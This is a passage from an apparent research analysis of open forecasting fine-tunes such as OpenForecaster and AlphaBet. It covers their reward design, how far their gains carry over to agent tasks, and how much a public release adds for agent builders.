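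Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. It lowered the Brier score by 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next brought no further improvement. The team suggests this is because each forecast earned its own reward, so the model got no credit for notes that improved its later forecasts.

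The AlphaBet team applied OpenForecaster's recipe to a model 13 times the size of the original. They generated 52,183 new questions from recent news with newer models and kept the original reward, so a builder can replace an outdated dataset by rerunning the generator. The benefits were less clear, since the Brier score got worse on Forecast-Dojo and improved on FutureX, where the margins of error overlap.

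Ye and colleagues attribute the weak result to training on fixed news passages, which gave the model no practice at research. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training. The scoring on Forecast-Dojo may also have lowered its result. OpenForecaster's format gives one answer and one probability, so the team divided the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. If the model gives its top answer 50% and there are seven alternatives, each gets about 7%, even if the model would have given one of them 40%.

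One training run of the AlphaBet recipe took about 62 hours on 136 H200 GPUs, or roughly 8,400 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 H100 GPU-hours for OpenForecaster. A large company can easily afford an AlphaBet run, but most academic groups and small teams would need a smaller model or a shorter run.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation distorts probabilities

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are, puts questions with large and small reward differences on the same scale. For forecasts, it also changes which probability training favors.

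Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. Half of the model's answers say 55% and half say 95%. The answers of 55% are closer to the truth, so training should favor them. With the ordinary yes-or-no Brier score as a penalty, the rewards are:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 55% | −0.2025 | −0.3025 |
| Reward for saying 95% | −0.0025 | −0.9025 |
| Mean reward | −0.1025 | −0.6025 |
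| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Advantage of 95%, mean subtracted | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Advantage of 95%, also divided | +1 | −1 |

The event happens 70% of the time, so without the division the average advantage of saying 95% is

0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.02

and training correctly discourages it. With the division, the average becomes

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

and training encourages it. The division makes the large penalty for a confident mistake count no more than the small gain from a confident success.

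Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that training then favors. For each outcome, divide its true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. In the example, the event happening gets 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7 and the event not happening gets 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1, so the effective target is

7 ÷ (7 + 1) = 0.875

Training therefore pushes the model toward 87.5% for an event with a 70% chance.

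The distortion can also compound. If the model's answers cluster around 70%, the formula gives a target of about 84%, and once they cluster around 84%, the target rises to about 93%. This could explain why Turtel and colleagues saw so many forecasts at exactly 0% and 100%. With three or more outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious or move probability to the wrong outcome. The formula is exact only for very large groups of answers that use the same evidence, but each of AlphaBet's attempts gathers its own.

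Experiments support the analysis. The AlphaBet team trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division and compared the models on Forecast-Dojo:

| Training reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair, so the models trained with the division chose the most likely outcome about as well as the others but stated worse probabilities. Both did worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.731. The log pair gives the cleaner comparison because invalid answers were about equally rare in both of its models. In the Brier pair, the division also led to 121 invalid answers instead of 3, which accounts for some of the gap.

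Bereket and Leskovec had already explained the yes-or-no case in 2025. An agent builder can now avoid the problem by deleting one operation from the training code.

### From forecasting agents to other agents

AlphaBet shows that recipes for forecasting models can help people build forecasting agents, but Ye and colleagues tested it only on forecasting, so it doesn't show that they help with general-purpose agents. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on the range of actions a system can take and how much it bases each action on earlier results. AlphaBet can take many steps and adjust its searches as it goes, but it has only three tools, none of which changes anything outside its workspace.

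Most of the model's improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities. Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model found before and after training, then asked several models to forecast from each set. Using the articles found after training lowered the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained model's score was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. Roughly four-fifths of the gain in this test therefore came from judging probabilities better, and the rest came from finding better information, which is the skill other agents would be more likely to need.

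The parts of a forecasting recipe differ in how readily builders can use them for other agent tasks:

| Rank | Part | What the new task must provide | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training settings | Several attempts and a score for each | Most agents trained by reinforcement learning |
| 2 | Reward | A checkable result and a stated probability | Agents that need to judge their own answers |
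| 3 | Environment | Questions that a text archive can answer | Search and research agents |
| 4 | Data generator | Documents containing short, definite answers | Search agents |

Builders can start with the settings, which depend least on the task. Skipping tool output during training and penalizing calls to nonexistent tools make sense for almost any agent. The exact numbers are less portable. Even on the same base model, the AlphaBet team used a learning rate ten times higher for OpenForecaster's recipe than for its own. Leaving out the division matters less for a coding agent whose programs pass or fail their tests, because the agent doesn't state a probability that could be distorted.

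The reward is easy to copy, but it requires the agent to give a probability. A builder could ask a coding agent how likely its program is to pass hidden tests, then add a Brier term to the usual reward for passing. This could teach the agent when to check its work again or ask for help, but it wouldn't directly teach the agent to write better programs. Brier rewards have already been used in other domains, which is some evidence that they are useful outside forecasting.

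Adapting the Forecast-Dojo environment to other tasks takes more work. A research agent could use the same search, reading and Python tools with different questions, and a builder could remove the date limits if those questions are not about the future. An agent that operates a website or repairs software would need a different environment. Forecast-Dojo also follows the approach of MLE-Dojo, an earlier environment for training agents to do machine learning engineering, so agent builders may find less in it that is new to them.

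The data generator ranks last because its prompts and most of its filters are specific to news. A builder could adapt it to write factual questions for a search agent, and the check for leaked answers would still be useful. For a software agent, the builder would need working programs, bugs to fix and tests that show whether a fix worked. The generator can't produce any of these.

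## Whether the gains carry over to agent tasks

The reversal argument depends on a specialized fine-tune improving reasoning beyond its own task. If training on news questions improves a model's reasoning more generally, the model may also be a better starting point for agents that repair software or operate websites. Otherwise, its release gives agent builders little more than a forecaster.

The direct evidence on forecasting fine-tunes comes only from question-answering tests. The results on agent tasks come from models trained in other ways, so what they imply for forecasting models depends on how similar the training was.

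### What forecasting training improved outside forecasting

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (difficult factual questions with short answers), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). The model answered without retrieved documents. Forecasting training improved its calibration on all three.

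Their conclusion concerns calibration, not accuracy, and either can change without the other. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and states an average confidence of 80%. If training lowers its average confidence to 45%, the model becomes much better calibrated without answering any more questions correctly. Calibration plausibly carries over more easily than knowledge because every question requires a judgment about how sure to be, while knowing Ukrainian politics helps with only a few.

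Chandak and colleagues suggest using the improved probabilities to reduce false answers, for example by replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". An agent could use them to decide whether to submit its work, check it or ask the user. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks correctly. An unnoticed mistake costs 10, and a check that finds and fixes any mistake costs 2, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. The value of the agent's confidence then depends on how good it is:

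| Stated confidence | What the agent does | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every task | Never checks | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 70% on every task | Always checks | 2 |
| 95% on the easier half and 45% on the harder half, both accurate | Checks only the harder half | 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 |

All three agents are equally good at the tasks. The second and third are perfectly calibrated, but only the third can tell which tasks it probably got wrong. A calibration test can't distinguish between these two, so a better calibration result doesn't show how much an agent would save.

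Nobody has measured whether OpenForecaster's gains carry over to agent tasks, and its published results include no agent benchmarks. Its test questions were self-contained, whereas an agent may have to judge whether a half-finished program will work after dozens of commands. Forecasting training also made the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite less consistent. An agent with the same fault might say a repair is likely to work when asked if it will succeed, but also say it is likely to fail when asked if it will fail. On a benchmark that counts only completed tasks, better calibration helps only if the agent has time to act on its doubts.

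### Transfer between kinds of reasoning

Reinforcement learning on one subject can improve a model at another, but the effect varies greatly between subjects. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what code does without running it). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from one subject at a time, then tested each model on all six. They found similar patterns at both sizes.

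The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when their training questions came from other subjects. They hardly improved at logic, simulation and table questions unless they had trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the original models had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out ability they already had.

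A further test supports this explanation. The researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with a version trained on all six subjects when both had 64 attempts, so the training had mostly increased how often the model found solutions it could already produce. On a type of logic puzzle that is probably rarer in the original training data, the trained models could solve puzzles that the original models could not.

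Training on other subjects also helped less on harder tests. It improved scores on short programming exercises and easier mathematics problems, but improved them much less on harder versions of both. It barely improved scores on the hardest tests, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

Specialized training can even harm skills outside its domain. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on either a broad set of mathematics problems or a harder selection. The harder selection gave better results in mathematics, including 21.7% rather than 15.8% on AIME. But on HumanEval, the test of short Python programs, the model trained on hard problems scored 73.1%, while the model trained on the broad set scored 82.3%. The first model's programming score collapsed after about 100 training steps, while its mathematics was still improving. A developer who filters a dataset to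 get the best specialist may therefore unintentionally reduce the gains on other tasks.

These results give some reason to expect a forecaster to be slightly better at programming, because programming is one of the subjects that gain from unrelated training. But Cheng and colleagues started from models with no earlier reinforcement learning, while OpenForecaster started from Qwen3-8B, which had already been through it. That earlier training had probably already brought out much of the ability that is easy to bring out. Simulation, the subject closest to what an agent does when it predicts the result of a command, was also one of the three that hardly gained from unrelated training.

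Gains from imitating written reasoning can also carry over. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) used abstract puzzles so that models could not pick up facts about the world. The puzzles covered deduction, which draws conclusions from rules; induction, here predicting the next number in a sequence; and abduction, which works backward from an observation to its likely explanation. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate solutions written by two larger models.

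The researchers then gave the trained models problems in ordinary language, such as detective stories and claims to verify. Scores rose by up to 14.6 points. Deduction training gave the best average results, although its lead over abduction training was small for Qwen3-8B, whose best averages were 70.1 and 69.3 respectively. The differences were clearer on the abstract puzzles, where deduction training improved each of the other two skills in 9 of 16 setups, while abduction training improved deduction in 4 and induction in 5.

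Forecasters rely heavily on induction to find patterns in past events and on abduction to infer causes from incomplete news. If the same ordering holds outside puzzles, forecasts would be less useful than logical proofs for teaching general reasoning. The quality of the reasoning also matters. When Qwen3-8B imitated solutions from the weaker of the two teachers, its puzzle scores fell in 43 of 48 cases. An agent builder who trains a strong model on a small forecaster's reasoning could see a similar loss. None of these tests involved tools or a series of actions.

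### When a learned strategy fails on harder problems

A model can learn a good method and still stop using it when the problem changes. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) designed a task that shows which method a model uses. The model receives a short program and its output, and has to find several inputs that would produce that output.

Suppose the program replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 34. The first digit must have been 3 or 8 and the second 4 or 9, so the possible inputs are 34, 39, 84 and 89. Pang and Wang call working backward like this "derivation", and guessing whole inputs and testing them "enumeration". With two digits there are only 100 inputs to try. With ten digits there are 10 billion, but derivation takes only ten short steps.

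After training on 18 programs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got about 90% right on new programs of the same difficulty and used derivation 85% of the time. On the three hardest sets of problems, it used derivation less than half the time. It often looped through guesses until it ran out of space. When the input and output had different lengths, its accuracy fell to 6%.

The model's choice of method seems to have been partly habitual. Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity that could predict the method better than chance before the model had written any reasoning. For a second model, the classifier could do so only after the model had gone through the program. The second model's training included an equal number of problems with exactly one solution, which encourage derivation because there is less to guess. It did about as well as the first model on familiar problems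 and much better on the harder ones.

The two models also differed on mathematics, although neither was trained on it here. Across six benchmarks, the original Qwen model averaged 35.1%, the model trained on one type of problem 35.9%, and the model trained on both types 39.8%. Most of the last gain came from three short contests, where a few problems can change the score a lot, so its size is uncertain.

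The two models looked almost identical on the task they were trained for, so a developer could not use those results to judge how well the gains would carry over to other tasks. A forecasting score has the same limitation, because two forecasters with the same Brier score may have learned different habits. One might consider several explanations and weigh the evidence for each, which could help an agent find a bug. The other might have learned how often certain kinds of news events happen, which would not help. Developers can only tell the two apart by testing them on tasks other than forecasting.

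### Learning to predict the results of actions

At least one kind of prediction training has raised scores on agent tasks. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained language models to predict what a computer environment will return after an agent acts. For example, if an agent types a command, the model predicts the terminal's output. The team calls such a model a language world model.

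One experiment tested whether learning to predict results also helps a model act. The team started with an internal version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and used reinforcement learning to improve its predictions. Each training example asked for a single response, and the model called no tools. The team then gave it tasks that require many steps and tool calls, without any further training:

| Benchmark | Similar to the training environments? | Before | After |
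|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | Yes | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software | Yes | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch, collecting facts from the web | Yes | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval, tasks for personal assistants | No | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench, similar assistant tasks | No | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4, calling software functions | No | 62.3 | 71.3 |

On BFCL, the gains were largest on tasks that required web search (15.5 points) or several turns (13.1 points). They were about 2 points on tasks that required only a single correct function call. This suggests that the training improved planning more than call formatting.

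One case shows how better predictions can change what an agent does. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected messages to the list's address. Before training, the model acted as if the server decides where to send a message before checking whether the recipient exists, and it kept editing the delivery route until time ran out. After training, it correctly predicted that the server checks the recipient first, so it added the address to the list of known recipients and completed the task. Across Terminal-Bench tasks, the share of the model's explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

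This result is encouraging for the idea that learning to predict can help a model act, and it shows that practice with single responses can improve work over many steps. OpenForecaster's training also used single responses and rewarded correct predictions. But the experiment started from an unfinished internal version of the Qwen model. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ordinary Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench, about what the internal version reached after prediction training. The experiment also had no comparison model with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on something else, so the gains may partly reflect reinforcement learning in general. And it ended before any agent training, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would last through that training.

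The training data were also much closer to agent work than news is, because they came from recorded interactions between agents and terminals, websites, phones and other software. Even the unfamiliar benchmarks were somewhat similar to the training data, since one of the project's seven types of environment consists of tool calls and their results, which resemble the function calls in BFCL. A model can learn how a mail server handles an unknown recipient from reading thousands of terminal sessions, but not from training to predict elections and court rulings.

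Training a model only on terminal sessions also improved its predictions in other digital environments, by 11.5 points for software repair and 11.8 for web search. These gains appeared within the first 10 training steps, which seems too soon for the model to have learned much about the other environments. More likely, the training brought out knowledge it already had. Forecasting training might do the same, which would be easy to check by having OpenForecaster and the original Qwen3-8B predict the results of commands and comparing their accuracy.

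### Moving between agent tasks

Even training on agent tasks does not reliably make a model better at other agent tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning in one of four text environments (an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and tested it in the other three. In early experiments, success in the unseen environments fell as success in the training environment rose.

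Models lost less of their other abilities when the training environment gave them a lot of information to sort through at each step, and when its tasks required longer, harder plans. The environment's realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban led to better results on the science laboratory tasks than training on the household tasks did, even though the two sets of tasks are similar. Adding irrelevant details to the environment's descriptions also helped, apparently because the model had to pick out what mattered.

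A forecaster with five news passages has to sort through a lot of information, some of it irrelevant, but it doesn't plan any actions. By these criteria it resembles the online shop, which had rich information and simple planning and ranked in the middle for preserving other abilities. This comparison is speculative, because Liu and colleagues studied only interactive environments. Their results on step-by-step reasoning are easier to apply, since both OpenForecaster and DR Tulu write out their reasoning. Keeping step-by-step reasoning on during training did not always improve performance in the training environment, but it was important for preserving performance elsewhere.

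The study also found that when a model first imitated expert examples from some environments, it kept those skills through later reinforcement learning but did worse in environments the examples did not cover. Most of DR Tulu's improvement came from imitating GPT-5's research sessions, so a builder who uses it as the basis for a software agent may start with a model that is better at searching but worse at programming than the original Qwen3-8B.

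In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report much better transfer. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. They work at Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the finished work passed, or zero if the model broke any existing feature that the tests protected.

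The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks. It solved 35 more of the 731 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro and 14 more of the 113 on DeepSWE, where the tasks involve adding new features to existing software. On SWE-Marathon, where agents build whole systems over several hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks instead of 1. The company ran each benchmark only once. The SWE-Marathon gain alone could be due to chance, but the combined improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. All of the benchmarks involve programming or similar computer work, so the results only show that the gains carry over within that field.

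Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, with the typical failed attempt passing 86% of the checks for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it wrote nearly everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, which caused 16 of 137 checks to fail. The trained model followed all the requirements. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work" and not new facts about programming. They chose their examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the examples can't show how often it made new mistakes.

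Mehta and colleagues also mention an earlier result from the company, in which training a model on long office tasks, none of them software engineering, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Office work and programming share little subject matter, but both require the model to keep track of instructions, use several tools and notice when something is unfinished. In another of the company's experiments, training on single responses with many constraints raised a score for remembering instructions through a conversation by 22.1 points. The company produced all of this evidence and has an interest in the result, so outside replication would make it more convincing.

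### Which fine-tunes are most likely to help agents

The agent studies suggest that whether training on one task helps with another depends more on whether the tasks involve similar ways of working than on whether they share a subject. Training on office tasks helped with programming because both require sustained work with tools, but training on hard mathematics made a model worse at simple programming tasks.

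DR Tulu is the only one of the published fine-tunes trained to act on the results of its own searches, so it is the most likely to help with other agent tasks. Its gains on unfamiliar kinds of search are consistent with this, but nobody has tested whether they extend to tasks such as software repair.

The research planner could help in a different way. Its rubric reward, like Surge's, gives credit for each requirement the model satisfies, so the planner might learn the same habit of following every instruction through to the end. Its gains across scientific fields also suggest that it learned something general about plans. But its grader only judges whether a plan looks complete, which can reward unnecessary detail, while Surge's checks run the finished program.

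The case for OpenForecaster rests mainly on its calibration, which could help an agent avoid some mistakes if the agent's software lets it check its work or ask for help. The decision-support models might make better use of calibrated probabilities, but they have trouble with unfamiliar framings, which is a reason to expect only modest gains on agent tasks. For both, it is plausible but unproven that the gains carry over to agents, and a large effect on general agents would be surprising.

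### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests a forecasting, research-planning or decision-support fine-tune on general agent benchmarks. AlphaBet is a forecasting agent, but its developers tested it only on forecasting. The direct test would give the same agent training to a base model and to the fine-tune made from it. For OpenForecaster, it would need three starting models:

| Starting model | Training before the agent stage | Purpose |
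|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | None beyond Alibaba's own | Shows what agent training achieves without the release |
| OpenForecaster | Forecasting questions | Shows the full effect of the fine-tune |
| Control model | The same amount of reinforcement learning with the same reward, on general-knowledge questions | Shows how much any such training would have achieved |

The control is necessary because almost any reinforcement learning can improve some skills. If OpenForecaster and the control both beat the original model by 4 points, training on forecasting has added nothing extra, and an agent builder could get the same improvement by training on a set of quiz questions.

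The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Test all three models on agent tasks before any agent training, with the same tools, instructions and step limits. The tasks should include software repair, computer use and web search.
2. Train each model on the same agent tasks with the same settings and computing power. Repeat the training several times, because results vary from run to run.
3. Test the models at regular intervals, including on types of task absent from the agent training.
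4. Ask each model how likely it is to have succeeded before it submits its work, and record whether it chooses to check.

The first test would show whether the gain carries over immediately, and the later ones whether it lasts. If the original model needs 200 training steps to reach a success rate that OpenForecaster reaches in 150, the release saves the builder a quarter of the training up to that point. If both models end training with the same success rate, the builder saves only time and money, which matter more to a small team than to a frontier laboratory. If OpenForecaster ends with a higher rate, the builder gets a better agent. It could also end with a lower rate, as the results of Liu and colleagues show, and the builder would then be better off not using it.

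The tasks must be easy enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to complete some of them. Liu and colleagues had to give Llama-3.1-8B extra training before their experiments because it almost never succeeded in two of the four environments, so its scores there were too low to show a decline. The test also needs many tasks. If two models each complete about a third of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 500 tasks, the margin is about 6 points. Giving both models the same tasks and several attempts at each would narrow it further.

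A similar experiment with DR Tulu could use the published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. This would separate the effect of imitating GPT-5 from the effect of practice with real searches. Yamin and colleagues' decision-support models would be easy to include, since each takes only one GPU to train.

A developer can run the first step before publishing, because it requires no training beyond the fine-tune itself and perhaps the control. A clear gain on agent tasks would be a good reason to hold back the weights until the other results are in. Finding no gain would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the model might still learn agent tasks faster with further training.

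## How much a release adds to what agent builders already have

Even if a fine-tune makes agents better, publishing it may change little, because agent builders may already have something as good or may soon get it. A release's marginal contribution is what it adds beyond what its recipients already had or would soon have gotten without it.

Suppose a small team's web agent completes 30% of its tasks. In January the team builds a published fine-tune into the agent, and the success rate rises to 34%. Without the release, a better open model would have brought the agent to 34% in May. The release therefore adds 4 percentage points for four months, plus anything the team built sooner because of the head start. If the team can also run the published recipe on the new model in May and reach 36%, the release still adds 2 points after that.

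### A method for measuring the difference

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for judging how much an open model adds to a risk beyond what closed models and older technology already pose. For example, an open model's ability to describe dangerous pathogens accurately doesn't by itself show that the model adds to the danger, because much of that information is already on the internet.

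The framework covers deliberate misuse, so using it for capability spillover is an adaptation. Its six steps might apply to OpenForecaster as follows:

1. Identify the threat, including who is behind it and what resources they have. Here, a small team uses the release to improve the forecasts of a research agent.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the open model. The team could already download gpt-oss-120b, which forecasts about as well.
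3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters against phishing. Building agents is legal, so the nearest equivalents are practical obstacles, such as the price of GPUs and a shortage of news articles.
4. Look for evidence that the open model makes a difference. The team could compare its agent using OpenForecaster with the same agent using gpt-oss-120b.
5. Ask how easily defenses could adapt. A developer can withhold parts of a release, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
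6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The main one here is how soon another open model or recipe would have done the same job.

Kapoor and colleagues apply the framework to two cases. They judge that open models currently add little to the risk of attackers finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders can use the models too. They judge the added risk considerable for fake intimate images, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and people without technical skills find the result much easier to use than Photoshop. By the same logic, a fine-tune adds most when it lets agent builders do something they couldn't do before.

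How much a release adds also depends on whether the developer compares it with releasing nothing or with offering a restricted service. The second comparison has to account for whatever leaks out of the service. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

### What each part adds for each recipient

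The ratings below are judgments about a release like OpenForecaster, not measurements. They apply to a recipient that wants its agent to forecast or do research.

| Part | Frontier laboratory | Company that releases open models | Small agent team | Academic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very small; its own models are stronger | Small, or moderate if it made the base model | Moderate while it uses the same base model | Moderate; a finished model to study |
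| Dataset | Small; it can make a bigger one | Small | Moderate until newer models know the answers | Moderate until newer models know the answers |
| Question generator | Small to moderate; it could run it at a much larger scale | Small to moderate | Large if it trains its own models | Large |
| Reward | Very small; earlier papers contain most of it | Very small | Small | Small |
| Training settings | Small; it has its own | Small | Moderate | Moderate |
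| Negative results | Small | Small to moderate | Large; they replace experiments it can't afford | Large |

Small teams and academic groups gain most from the question generator and the negative results. Nearly all the ratings would be lower for an agent that repairs software, though the rating for the training settings would change least.

### Reasons to expect a small contribution

Open models improve quickly even if nobody publishes a fine-tune. Epoch AI estimated that they lagged closed models by four months from January to late May 2026, but its method favors open models. It recalculated its capability index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher than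 the leader's.

The lag suggests how long agent builders would wait for a general reasoning gain that frontier models already have. Among open models, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the same month as OpenForecaster, scores 146.5 on the index, and Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. A builder could have gained about 5 points in under five months just by switching models, although the margins of error are several points wide. By comparison, the average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points.

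The true lag is probably longer than the index shows, for two reasons. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimize harder for the public tests. The index leaves out models that the leading laboratories keep to themselves. If the lag is longer, the laboratories have even less use for a small fine-tune, but builders who rely on open models would have to wait longer for the same gain. A team with one GPU might wait longer still, because it can't run the largest open models. The index also measures general capability, and a better general model isn't necessarily a better forecaster.

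Leading laboratories can also afford to do this work. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, which implies costs of about $21 billion. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, the computing for all of OpenForecaster's experiments cost about $50,000, which OpenAI spends in about 20 seconds. This doesn't prove that OpenAI has a forecasting program. A laboratory that could easily build a forecasting dataset may never have done so, and a public success might persuade it to try.

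Three groups also published similar recipes for training forecasters between May 2025 and March 2026, so if one had kept its method private, builders could probably have used another's within months. But if everyone had kept their methods private, the recipes would probably have taken longer to develop, since the OpenForecaster team built on Lightning Rod's work.

### Reasons to expect a larger contribution

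A release can determine whether a small team attempts a project. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, argue that cheaper fine-tuning lets more people build capable models. For example, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to train adapters, reduced the number of trained weights for GPT-3 about ten-thousandfold with little apparent loss of performance. Combining LoRA with less precise storage of the model's weights can cut fine-tuning memory by a factor of 15.

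As training gets cheaper, finished weights save a team less money. The team still needs good data and has to know which experiments are worth running, so more of a release's value shifts to the dataset, the question generator and the negative results.

Chan and colleagues also describe how groups can share costs by combining fine-tunes of the same base model. If one group fine-tunes the base model for a language and another fine-tunes it for a task, a third can combine the two fine-tunes to perform the task in that language. Neither of the first two groups has to pay for the combined skill or find training data for it. Chan and colleagues consider it highly speculative that combining fine-tunes could produce a model with expert ability in several fields.

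Many releases can together have a large effect even when each one adds little. Suppose three groups publish equally good question generators. If one group withdraws its generator, agent builders use another, so each group can correctly conclude that its own release adds almost nothing. But if all three withdraw, every builder has to write its own. Savings from releases that solve different problems also add up, so ten releases that each save a team two weeks save it 20 weeks in total.

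A developer that considers only its own release will miss this effect. It can also ask what would happen if every developer in its position published, but the answer is useful mainly if they can coordinate. Kapoor and colleagues list coordination among the problems their framework can identify but not solve.

### When agents do the fine-tuning

AI agents can now do some of this work. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can improve small language models by choosing their training data. In each of five rounds, an agent searched Hugging Face for datasets and selected up to 40,000 examples. A fixed program then fine-tuned the model on them, using a learning rate and a few other settings that the agent chose. The agent saw the results in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming before starting the next round. The final scores came from separate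 tests that the agent never saw.

The experiment used three base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. These are the average changes across all models and subjects, using the version of each model that did best on the tests the agent could see:

| Agent | Average change |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | +2.3 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.6 points |
| CheetahClaw with DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.3 points |

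Claude Code's largest gain, 14.8 points in medicine, came partly from better answer formatting, because the original model often failed to end its answer with an option letter. Mathematics scores usually fell. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the agent's best round came before its last, so further work often made the model worse.

Automation makes published material easier to apply. The instructions for one run gave the agent about 30 minutes and $3 of its own model use per round, excluding training costs. At that price, a team without a data specialist could have an agent try a newly published dataset on the team's model. The agents also relied on other people to clean the data. In 49 of the 50 logged rounds, the agent never opened a full example before choosing its data. An agent working this way could easily train on questions that contain their own answers. Training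 on such questions made Qwen3-8B a worse forecaster in the OpenForecaster experiments. An already clean dataset is therefore more useful to this kind of agent than to a careful human team.

Automation may also make the lessons of a release easier to rediscover. In one run, Claude Code's first choice of data lowered the mathematics score by 20.1 points. In the second round, it started again from the original model with different data and finished above the original score. Wang and colleagues note that the agents tended to choose datasets with short answers. The agent recovered without a published warning about such data, though a warning might have saved it one round out of five.

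The evidence for both effects is indirect because the agents chose only data and a few settings. They had no published recipe and could not invent a training method. A direct test would be to give some agents OpenForecaster's paper and code, give others only a news archive, and compare how long each group takes to train an equally good forecaster.

Automation could increase or decrease how much a release adds overall. If automation cuts each team's saving to a tenth but ten times as many teams use the release, the total saving stays the same.

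### The release compared with API fees

When a developer leaves a frontier API, the provider loses revenue, usage data and evidence of demand. Revenue is the easiest to estimate. Suppose the developer would have paid OpenAI $1 million a year.

Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September. The fee would be about 0.0014% of that. A later EconoTimes article, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), reports a lower figure, unchanged in two months. The fee would be 0.002% of that figure.

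The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's quarterly results. According to Mills, annualized revenue grew by more than 70% during the third quarter. If it had risen steadily from about $41 billion to $70 billion, revenue for the quarter would have been roughly $14 billion, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports only $10 billion. Annualized revenue is often one month's sales multiplied by 12, as CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* explains, so one strong month can inflate it.

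The choice of laboratory makes little difference. The Straits Times puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, and $1 million a year is about 0.0015% of that revenue annualized. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the two companies account differently for some sales through cloud partners, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

The fee would cover about six minutes of OpenAI's operating costs at the third-quarter rate. Some of it would pay for answering the developer's requests, so less than $1 million would be left for research.

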